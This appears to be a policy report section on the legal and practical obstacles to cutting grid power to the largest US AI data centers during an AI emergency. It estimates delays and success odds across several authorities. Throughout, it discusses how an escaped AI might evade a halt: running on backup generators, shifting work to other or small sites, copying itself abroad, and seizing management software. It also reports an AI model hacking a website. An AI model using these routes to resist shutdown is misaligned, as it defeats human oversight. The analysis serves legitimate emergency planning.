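An official who found a usable legal authority would still have to get it applied at every site that mattered. Epoch AI's database of the largest AI data centers lists each site's location, chip owner, users and power capacity, which is enough to work out who would have to agree to a halt.

In July 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was second, with about 1 million. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses was third, followed by Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta. The five sites were in five different states.

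### Seven sites and three developers

The example below covers seven sites and three developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Three of the sites come from Epoch AI's July ranking, and a fourth, Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, was fifth in April, according to Epoch. The other three are large campuses announced by Microsoft and Google. Google doesn't disclose which models run where, so its rows show how widely one developer's computing can be spread, not where its best model is.

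| Site | Developer | State | Utility | Type of utility | Grid operator | Body that could try to order a disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | Texas | Probably AEP Texas | Investor-owned | ERCOT | PUCT |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | Georgia | Georgia Power | Investor-owned | None; Southern Company runs the grid | State commission |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | Wisconsin | We Energies | Investor-owned | MISO | State commission |
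| New Carlisle | Anthropic | Indiana | Indiana Michigan Power | Investor-owned | PJM | State commission |
| New Albany | Google | Ohio | AEP Ohio | Investor-owned | PJM | State commission |
| Pryor | Google | Oklahoma | Grand River Dam Authority | State-owned | SPP | The authority's own board |
| Omaha | Google | Nebraska | Omaha Public Power District | Public power district | SPP | The district's elected board |

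The last column names the body that regulates the utility or, for public power, runs it. The wording is "could try" because none of these bodies has a clear power to cut off a paying customer over its AI model. In some states, including Virginia, the governor would have a better claim to that power than the commission, but the number of authorities involved would be the same.

OpenAI's three sites are in three states, each with a different utility, commission and grid. Google's sites are also in three states, under three governing bodies, two of which run their own utilities. Anthropic has only one site in the table, but it also rents chips from Google, so stopping all of its models could also require an order in one of Google's states. Together, the three developers' sites fall under seven authorities in seven states. Including Colossus 2 would add an eighth authority, TVA, though TVA couldn't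 turn off the gas turbines that supply most of that site's power.

There are fewer control rooms than authorities. Every load on the grid belongs to exactly one balancing authority, so it would be clear which control room was responsible for each site. Six balancing authorities (ERCOT, Southern Company, MISO, PJM, SPP and TVA) cover all eight sites. Ownership of the utilities is also more concentrated. American Electric Power, a holding company, owns Indiana Michigan Power, AEP Ohio and AEP Texas. If AEP Texas does serve Abilene, American Electric Power's dispatchers could disconnect three of the seven sites in the table, but the company would have to answer to three different state commissions.

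The number of authorities also grows more slowly than the number of sites. In July, Epoch's database covered 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa, for a total of 37 in those five states. A Texas official with a firm legal basis could act on more sites than an official in any other state.

Officials would have to keep any such list up to date, because the ranking can change within months. Between its April and July rankings, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by about a third, and Prometheus replaced Pryor in the top five.

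### From the energy secretary to the customer in PJM

Two of the seven sites are in PJM's region, where DOE has used its emergency power most often to get large customers onto their own generators. The order of June 30, 2026, described in The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, is the closest thing to a rehearsal. If PJM had needed to use it at New Carlisle, the instruction would have passed through five organizations or levels:

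1. **PJM asks DOE.** PJM applied on June 27, when it expected demand to reach about 163,000 megawatts five days later.
2. **The energy secretary signs.** Chris Wright did so three days after the application. In May he had taken one day, as Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) reported.
3. **PJM instructs the transmission owner.** As with the May order, its dispatchers had to wait for an Energy Emergency Alert 3, so on a mild day the chain would stop here.
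4. **The transmission owner alerts the local utility.** At New Carlisle both belong to American Electric Power. In NOVEC's territory in Northern Virginia the message would have to go from Dominion to a separate company.
5. **The local utility contacts the customer.** The customer starts its generators and stops drawing power from the grid.

PJM told DOE that utilities might have to help with the last step by disconnecting customers "where lawful". The phrase doesn't settle whether a disconnection would be lawful, which is the question that would matter most in a halt. A utility would have to check state law and its tariff, so a cautious utility's lawyers could hold up this fifth step after the energy secretary, PJM and the transmission owner had completed theirs.

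In early July, as demand on its system set a record, PJM told data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, according to Hoplamazian in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. The warning shows that PJM and the utilities have some way to get a message to large customers, and that PJM considers 15 minutes a reasonable time for a data center to leave the grid. PJM never told them to switch, so the warning doesn't show how many would have managed it.

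A warning like this would probably undermine a halt, because it is meant to let customers prepare. With 15 minutes' notice, a data center company can start its generators smoothly and lose no computing.

### PJM's proposal to cut data centers before households

As in other load shedding, PJM sets how much demand to cut and the utilities choose which customers to cut. Exelon (2026), which owns the utilities serving Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, wrote in a March paper for a PJM meeting that PJM "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads" to cut their demand. Canary Media quoted one observer who called the choice of customers and circuits "exclusively state jurisdiction" under the Federal Power Act.

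This became a practical problem because data centers are growing faster than power plants. PJM's latest capacity auction ended about 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Some customers will have to go without power on the worst days, and state law and utility plans mostly spread those cuts across households and other customers alike.

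PJM initially considered keeping a list of large customers and letting each state decide whether to cut their power first. The state regulators' association, the Organization of PJM States, objected in June. OPSI (2026) warned that this allowed "potentially 14 different responses" (PJM covers all or part of 13 states, plus Washington, D.C.) and would probably produce a patchwork that left homes exposed to power cuts.

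On August 13, PJM (2026) sent FERC a stronger version, which it called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) and Power Magazine describe how it would have worked:

- It covered new customers with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more that started service after June 1, 2027. They could avoid it by bringing enough new generating capacity to match their demand.
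- PJM would calculate how much uncovered demand each utility's area had, and tell the utility to cut that many megawatts when reserves ran low.
- The cut would come early, before PJM called on customers who are paid to reduce their use, and long before blackouts.
- States and utilities would decide which large customers had to comply. Those with backup generators could switch to them.

The plan wouldn't have helped much with a halt even if FERC had approved it, because it left out every data center already running and, like Texas's backup provision, let sites keep computing on their own generators. But it was the first attempt by a US grid operator of PJM's size to make data centers the first customers to be disconnected, and PJM acknowledged the limits of its authority. Three days before the filing, Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, wrote to a group of state legislators that the states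 "are ultimately responsible for determining curtailment priority at the more granular customer level." PJM also told the press that it doesn't currently have the authority to curtail power to these sites and would need the cooperation of individual state governments, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

The American Public Power Association noted that PJM had designed the proposal to avoid conflict with the states by letting them choose the customers. FERC still rejected the service on October 9, partly on jurisdictional grounds. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC accepted only the definition of a large load and the list of large customers, which PJM calls the Large Load Registry. According to a summary in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026),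 the ruling left the issue "largely in the hands of states", so PJM has ended up roughly where state regulators feared in June that it would.

An official planning a halt could still use the registry to find out which sites would keep running after their grid power was cut, and whether they burn diesel or gas. PJM intends it to cover existing customers as well as new ones, and to record each site's size, location, backup generation and fuel. States, utilities and regulators can see it, subject to confidentiality rules. It won't record which company's models run at each site, and neither will the national registry NERC is planning. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company, for the owners and the operators of large computing loads.

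### Time to decide and time to switch

People who call a power cut fast or slow are often talking about different parts of it. Time to decide covers finding the facts, holding meetings, getting signatures and dealing with courts. Time to switch starts when the utility has an order it accepts and ends when the site is off the grid. The cases so far give a rough idea of each:

| Case | Part | How long |
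|---|---|---|
| DOE approves PJM's backup requests, May and June 2026 | Deciding | One day, then three days |
| NOVEC's board meets to consider a disconnection, under its bylaws | Deciding | Same day to five days |
| FERC rules on PJM's August 2026 proposal | Deciding | 57 days |
| PJM's July 2026 warning to large customers | Switching | 15 minutes |
| The second Goodnight data center must drop its load | Switching | 30 minutes |
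| Knoxville's utility acts on TVA's 2022 orders | Both | 35 to 40 minutes, then four |

Deciding to cut power took days or weeks, while the switching took no more than an hour. In Knoxville, the switching must have taken at most the four minutes the utility needed on the second day. In February 2021, ERCOT's utilities disconnected about 10,000 megawatts of demand in roughly an hour.

DOE's one-day and three-day approvals are the best available evidence of how quickly the federal government can decide, but DOE gave them under very favorable conditions. PJM asked for the orders, DOE had issued similar ones in January, and nobody named in them had much reason to object. A request to shut down OpenAI's or Google's sites would be the first of its kind, and the companies' lawyers would oppose it immediately. An official who started with no draft order and no agreed standard of evidence would probably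 need at least three days. There would be much less to dispute if the developer itself reported losing control of its AI and supported the cutoff.

Operators would also need time to stage the cuts, because the disconnection itself would disturb the grid. Hoplamazian reports that a group of Northern Virginia data centers abruptly switched from the grid to their own backup power in the summer of 2026, removing about 3 percent of demand and changing the grid's frequency. Reuters traced voltage disturbances as far as Chicago. The grid survived that unplanned event, so a planned cut of similar size should be manageable. But dispatchers would want to lower generation in step with the load, which could take perhaps an hour or two if several gigawatts were leaving one region. Spreading the cuts across six balancing authorities would make each one's share easier to absorb.

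Backup and on-site generation could add the longest delay. Data centers typically store a day or two of diesel, and Abilene has gas turbines on site. If the owner refused to turn its generators off, the models could run until the fuel ran out, or longer if suppliers kept delivering it. But when Microsoft opened Fairwater Atlanta, it said it had left out backup generators and batteries for the AI chips because the local grid was reliable enough. If Georgia Power opened a breaker there, those chips should stop almost immediately.

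### Why the slowest authority matters most

A halt that has to cover every site is complete only when the last authority acts. If eight authorities (the seven in the table and TVA) each have an independent 90 percent chance of ordering the disconnection in time, the chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, which leaves a 57 percent chance that at least one site stays on.

These inputs are purely illustrative. Nobody has data on how a state commission would respond to a request like this, and 90 percent may be much too high for the boards and commissions that have no clear legal power to grant it. The calculation is useful for showing how quickly good odds at each site turn into poor odds overall:

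| Authorities that must all act | Each is 90 percent likely to | Each is 99 percent likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Anthropic's site in the table) | 90% | 99% |
| 3 (OpenAI's sites) | 73% | 97% |
| 7 (all three developers) | 48% | 93% |
| 8 (with Colossus 2) | 43% | 92% |
| 14 (every state in PJM, and Washington, D.C.) | 23% | 87% |

For a 90 percent chance that all eight authorities act, each would need to be 98.7 percent likely to act. Public bodies are rarely that reliable when they do something for the first time in an emergency. An authority gets that reliable by having a law, a form and a phone number ready beforehand.

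If each of the eight has a 90 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least seven act is 81 percent. That would provide most of the benefit if the dangerous system couldn't leave the building it was in. If it could move its work, the eighth site might be all it needed. For example, Microsoft built its two Fairwater sites to work together over its own network, so a training run interrupted at one site might be able to resume at the other.

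The same problem appears when every authority eventually agrees but some take longer than others. Suppose each needs 24 hours on average, and that an authority which hasn't acted yet is equally likely to act in any given hour. With eight of them working at once, the first order should come after about 3 hours (24 ÷ 8). Seven are left, so the next takes about another 3.4 hours (24 ÷ 7), and so on:

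3 + 3.4 + 4 + 4.8 + 6 + 8 + 12 + 24 ≈ 65 hours

On average, a single authority would take 24 hours, OpenAI's three would take 44, and all eight would take 65. Waiting for the last of the eight accounts for more than a third of the 65 hours. Switching adds only an hour or two.

Real decisions won't follow this pattern exactly, because officials have deadlines and watch what their neighbors do. But an official running a halt would still have to choose between cutting power site by site and cutting it everywhere together. In the example, if each utility opened its breakers as soon as it had an order, the first site would lose power about 62 hours before the last, giving the company or the AI system itself more than two days to react. To cut all the sites at about the same time, the first seven utilities would have to hold their orders until the eighth arrived. The system would keep running everywhere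 for those two and a half days, and eight public bodies, some of which have to publish notice of their meetings, would have to keep the plan secret.

### When the authorities don't decide independently

The calculation assumes that the eight authorities decide independently. This is unrealistic, because they would probably all get the same request, with the same evidence, from the same federal officials.

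A shared request ties the authorities' decisions together, which can make it more likely that all of them act. Suppose the evidence is convincing nine times out of ten. When it is, each authority has a 98 percent chance of acting, and when it isn't, only 18 percent. Each authority's overall chance is still 90 percent (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18), but the chance that all eight act rises from 43 percent, if they decided independently, to about 77 percent (0.9 × 0.98⁸, plus a negligible amount from the other case). Failures now tend to happen together, so when the evidence is weak, most authorities don't act. That is the desired outcome if the evidence is weak because the danger isn't real.

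Shared opposition would lower the chance of a complete halt. Suppose there is a one in five chance that three of the eight authorities refuse together, perhaps because their governors distrust the president or because the same company has lobbied all three, and that otherwise each has an independent 90 percent chance of acting, as before. The chance of a complete halt falls to 34 percent (0.8 × 0.43), and in the bad case three sites stay on instead of one. Shared refusal is plausible. When Roosevelt asked the southeastern governors in 1941 to adopt daylight saving time to save electricity, Florida and Georgia both refused. Turning off a data center would cost a state far more tax revenue than changing its clocks, and a governor who has spent years recruiting AI companies would need a lot of persuading to do it at Washington's request.

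Lawsuits would also link the decisions. If each state issued its own order, the developers would have to sue in several courts, and no single judge could restore power everywhere. But an early ruling against one order would make the others easier to challenge, because judges read one another's rulings. A single federal order would spare the secretary from persuading eight authorities, but one court could quickly undo the whole halt.

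## How much of the delay comes from divided authority, and how could it be shortened?

In the example with eight authorities, dividing the decision added about 41 hours, raising the average from 24 to 65. Those hours matter less if officials can bypass the utilities and order the AI companies to stop, or if other parts of a halt take even longer. Data centers can run for a time without the grid, their work can move to other sites, and officials may need days to recognize the emergency.

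### Ordering the AI companies to stop

Only five companies run the computers at the eight sites: Oracle in Abilene, Microsoft at its two Fairwater sites, Amazon at New Carlisle, SpaceXAI at Colossus 2, and Google at the other three. Their staff could shut down the servers in an orderly way and turn off the generators, which no utility can do. An order to a developer would also cover its models in other companies' buildings, which is useful because SpaceXAI sells computing at Colossus 1 to Anthropic and at Colossus 2 to Google, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

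Congress is considering this approach in the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill came after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants the bill passed in the session that ends in January.

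A company might refuse an order to shut down its AI system, or the system might no longer obey the company. If the developer refuses but another company runs the site, officials can turn to that company. Amazon's staff, for example, can switch off New Carlisle whether or not Anthropic agrees. This wouldn't work for Google or SpaceXAI, which both develop models and run the sites. A utility can open its breakers without the company's cooperation, and an AI system that had taken over the company's management software wouldn't automatically control them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which end when someone breaks the connection between systems, from an adversarial AI that adapts to each countermeasure. A grid cut would mostly be a fallback for adversarial cases, when delay would be most dangerous.

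### How long sites could run without the grid

Most data centers have diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, set a 12-hour minimum of stored fuel for its ratings, according to Mission Critical. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. Some business leaders in Texas, where data centers may have to leave the grid more often, are considering 50 to 100 hours, a BloombergNEF analyst says in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*.

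A company that resisted a halt could try to refuel its diesel generators. A large generator burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a site drawing a gigawatt would need about 1.7 million gallons a day, or more than 200 tanker trucks. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls refueling a site half that size nearly impossible during an outage. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators as an alternative, but the arithmetic supports its claim. Police with a court order could also stop the trucks at the gate.

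Pollution law also limits the use of diesel generators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that federal permit requirements become much stricter above 100 tons of pollutants a year, which a gigawatt of generators could emit within hours. But a company already defying a halt might accept the fines.

Sites with their own gas plants could keep running without grid power as long as they had gas. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted about 2 gigawatts of such plants operating at US data centers in mid-2026, including 1,498 megawatts at the two Colossus sites, 360 at Abilene, and 132 at a site in Sterling, Virginia. These plants amount to a tenth or less of US AI capacity.

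| Power after a grid cut | Example | How long computing could continue | Rough share of US AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup for the AI chips | Fairwater Atlanta | Seconds or minutes | Unknown, probably a minority |
| Diesel generators | New Carlisle | 12 to 96 hours | Probably most |
| Own gas plant | Colossus 2 | As long as gas is available | A tenth or less |

Some sites belong in more than one row. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Abilene's computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts, so its turbines could run roughly a third of the site once cooling is included. New Carlisle, which became the largest site in November at 1,037 megawatts, probably has diesel backup for only part of its load. Plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, list 238 emergency diesel generators. At the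 usual two to four megawatts each, they would supply about 480 to 950 megawatts.

The share of data centers with on-site gas plants is likely to grow. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts of these plants to be operating by the end of 2027. Epoch AI projected that US AI data centers would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by then. If they need 30 gigawatts, on-site plants could supply between a sixth and more than two-fifths of it. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, reports that on-site generation is forecast to supply 36 percent of the data center capacity added between 2026 and 2030.

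These plants are less dependable than the totals suggest. Axios reports that turbines at an off-grid site in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, leaving it on diesel, and that Abilene reportedly went offline for days because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that AI computing also makes demand swing rapidly, which wears out generators and batteries early. A site that lost grid power might therefore stop sooner than its owner planned, but nobody could count on that in an emergency.

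Even if one official could open every breaker at once, the other sites would take up to four days to lose power, and Colossus 2 would still be running after that. At diesel sites, backup generators could cause as much delay as divided authority. Cutting off generators and fuel deliveries as well would involve more authorities, such as state air regulators and the companies and agencies that control gas pipelines.

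### Moving the work elsewhere

A company could easily move the work of answering its American users' requests to another state or continent without their noticing. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so Epoch AI concludes that distance matters little.

A site could run hundreds of copies of a very large AI model and still draw less than the 75 megawatts at which most of Texas's rules for large customers begin. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips and draw about 140 kilowatts. One cabinet has enough memory to run a copy of such a model, and roughly 400 cabinets, with their cooling, would fit below the threshold.

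Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large US sites had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, so shutting down all 13 would leave about 85 percent with electricity. Most of the remaining chips are busy with other work, though, and to use them a developer would have to take them from its own products or persuade a cloud company to take them from other customers.

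Training a new model is harder to move because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI expected most developers to keep each training run at a single site for the following two years. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are an exception. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an executive says "a network of sites" supports one training job.

These factors make a partial cut less effective and make it more important to act everywhere at once, which divided authority makes difficult. If a system's work moves abroad, no American official can cut power to the data center in Norway or the Gulf that runs it. The best defense is to cut a site's data connections before its electricity, so that the system can't copy itself out while officials collect orders. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a system has escaped control but still depends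 on computers that officials can identify. A grid cut would be most useful during this window, which could easily close within 65 hours.

### Recognizing the emergency

RAND's four exercises began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. Smith and colleagues found that the players' responses depended on who was responsible, and some of those responses ruled out others. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped control. The scenario's designers had confirmation that AI agents were responsible arrive about a week later. That interval isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take, though it is plausible.

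The players thought some steps were worth taking before anyone knew the cause, including isolating data centers that might be compromised, so officials could start collecting orders during the investigation instead of after it. They would still need to know which sites to suspect, and the players expected to depend on the owners of the affected networks for that information.

Slow detection and divided authority also make each other worse. Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold, so eight authorities would each have to decide what evidence was enough. Players in one exercise also worried that an AI system might have compromised the phone and data networks, and calling eight authorities over unreliable networks would be harder than calling one.

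The figures so far allow a rough estimate of how much delay comes from the division itself. The table assumes that everything happens in sequence and that diesel lasts 48 hours:

| Stage | Attack of unknown origin | Developer reports losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 168 hours | 0 |
| Decision, if one authority decided | 24 | 24 |
| Extra time because eight decide | 41 | 41 |
| Switching off the grid supply | 2 | 2 |
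| Diesel runs out | 48 | 48 |
| **Total** | **283 hours** | **115 hours** |
| **Share due to division** | **14 percent** | **36 percent** |

If the sites had no backup power and the developer reported the problem itself, divided authority would account for 41 of 67 hours, or about 61 percent. The 24 and 41 hours come from an illustrative example and could be several times too high or too low, so the percentages show only that other stages can easily take longer.

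The table also leaves out the 57 percent chance, in the earlier example, that at least one authority fails to act in time. Divided authority probably does more harm through this risk than through delay, because a slow halt may still work, but one that leaves a site running could fail completely.

### The case for keeping authority divided

If federal officials doubted a warning or favored the company involved, a state could still act. Virginia's governor, for example, could try to use the state's disaster law against sites in Virginia. State officials already obstruct AI projects for other reasons. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and OpenAI plan as part of Stargate. One state's action would help most if the dangerous model ran only in that state, because otherwise its work could move to sites elsewhere.

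Divided authority also protects companies from an official who invents an emergency. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act warned of this within a day of its introduction, and Charles (2026) suggests in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The defense secretary's threat against Anthropic and the energy secretary's orders for the Campbell coal plant make the worry reasonable.

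In the earlier example of shared evidence, each authority has an 18 percent chance of acting when the evidence is weak. The chance that all eight would then cut power is about one in a million, but the chance that at least one would is 80 percent. Divided authority nearly rules out a baseless shutdown of the whole industry, but it does much less to protect a company from a single mistaken governor. A president who pressed friendly governors to act together would make a baseless shutdown considerably more likely.

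States compete for data centers, which makes any one of them less likely to act alone. Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle is building Project Jupiter, approved a 30-year property tax reduction for the project and $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, more than the state's annual economic output. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process, with no public hearing, for power plants that serve a single site. Levy's *US Grids Shift Strategy Under Data Center Strain* reports that when PJM suggested in 2025 that new data centers might lose power in emergencies, a group of Bitcoin miners and data center developers warned that PJM's states compete with other regions for investment.

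A short halt may cost a state less money than its governor would fear. Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, according to George Mason University (2026). A site that drew a gigawatt all year would owe about $96 million. But the state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year and expects to reach that amount, so cutting off one site for a few days would probably not reduce its revenue from this tax. A governor would worry more about losing future data centers to other states, such as Ohio.

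### What would shorten the delay

No utility, state or federal agency has publicly adopted a procedure for cutting power because of an AI emergency. Officials have adopted or proposed parts of one for other purposes:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection terms in contracts and tariffs | The utility's lack of grounds and its fear of damages | Approval by a regulator or board, and the customer's consent if the term is in a contract | Adopted for grid emergencies; an AI clause is an option |
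| Agreements signed in advance | The wait for the slowest authority | Legal power that each signer already has | Option |
| Federal shutdown statute | Missing authority in every state | An act of Congress | Formally proposed for AI developers; extending it to utilities is an option |
| Joint exercises | Unknown contacts and unfamiliar procedures | Staff time | RAND recommends drills for developers; a drill with several utilities is an option |

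Contract and tariff terms are the easiest to write because data centers already accept similar ones. Texas requires disconnection equipment for new large customers, and in 2025 Google agreed to postpone non-urgent computing in Fort Wayne, Indiana, when the grid is strained. Levy reports that the utility, Indiana Michigan Power, which also serves New Carlisle, kept important details of that contract secret.

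An AI clause could name the official who certifies the emergency, limit how long the cutoff lasts, and waive the customer's claims for damages. Its most valuable term would be a promise by the customer to turn off its own generators, which the utility can't switch. A company that expected to resist a halt wouldn't volunteer for this, but it might accept the clause to get power sooner, as the Goodnight developers accepted theirs. Sites already running are harder to include, but a state commission could add the clause to a tariff, which binds existing customers too. Commissions are willing to set demanding terms, as in Ohio, where the tariff already makes new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their requested capacity for 12 years.

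Advance agreements could shorten the time between the first order and the last. Governors, TVA, Bonneville and the grid operators could settle beforehand what evidence they would accept, who would present it, and how quickly each would answer. If eight signers promised to answer within 12 hours, the last answer would arrive by then instead of after 65 hours on average, though any of them could still say no. The signers could also agree not to restore power separately, because Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to where they started.

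The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined, is a partial model for an agreement among states on AI emergencies. It lets governors send one another personnel and equipment after a disaster, but it doesn't give them authority over private customers. An agreement on AI emergencies couldn't do that either, so Ohio's governor would still need an energy shortage or a new state law to order a data center's power cut.

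A federal statute would do the most to shorten the delay, but it would also remove most of the protection against a false emergency. Congress could reduce that danger by letting officials act first but requiring a judge to confirm the order within days. It already does this for emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, for which the attorney general must seek a judge's approval within seven days. Compensating companies would make them less likely to fight an order. Thomas estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so paying owners for lost revenue would cost about $30 million a day per gigawatt.

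**Joint exercises** need no new law. The current officials in RAND's exercises came from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, so apparently nobody now responsible for the grid took part. NERC already runs a national exercise on grid attacks every two years, the next in 2027, and could add a scenario in which officials ask for power to be cut to several data centers.

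Such a drill could stop before anyone opened a breaker. Each utility's dispatcher would read back the breaker numbers for the named site, each authority would state what it needed before it could sign, and each data center would report how long its fuel would last. Organizers would then have measured times to replace the 24 hours assumed here, and a list of the authorities that couldn't sign at all.
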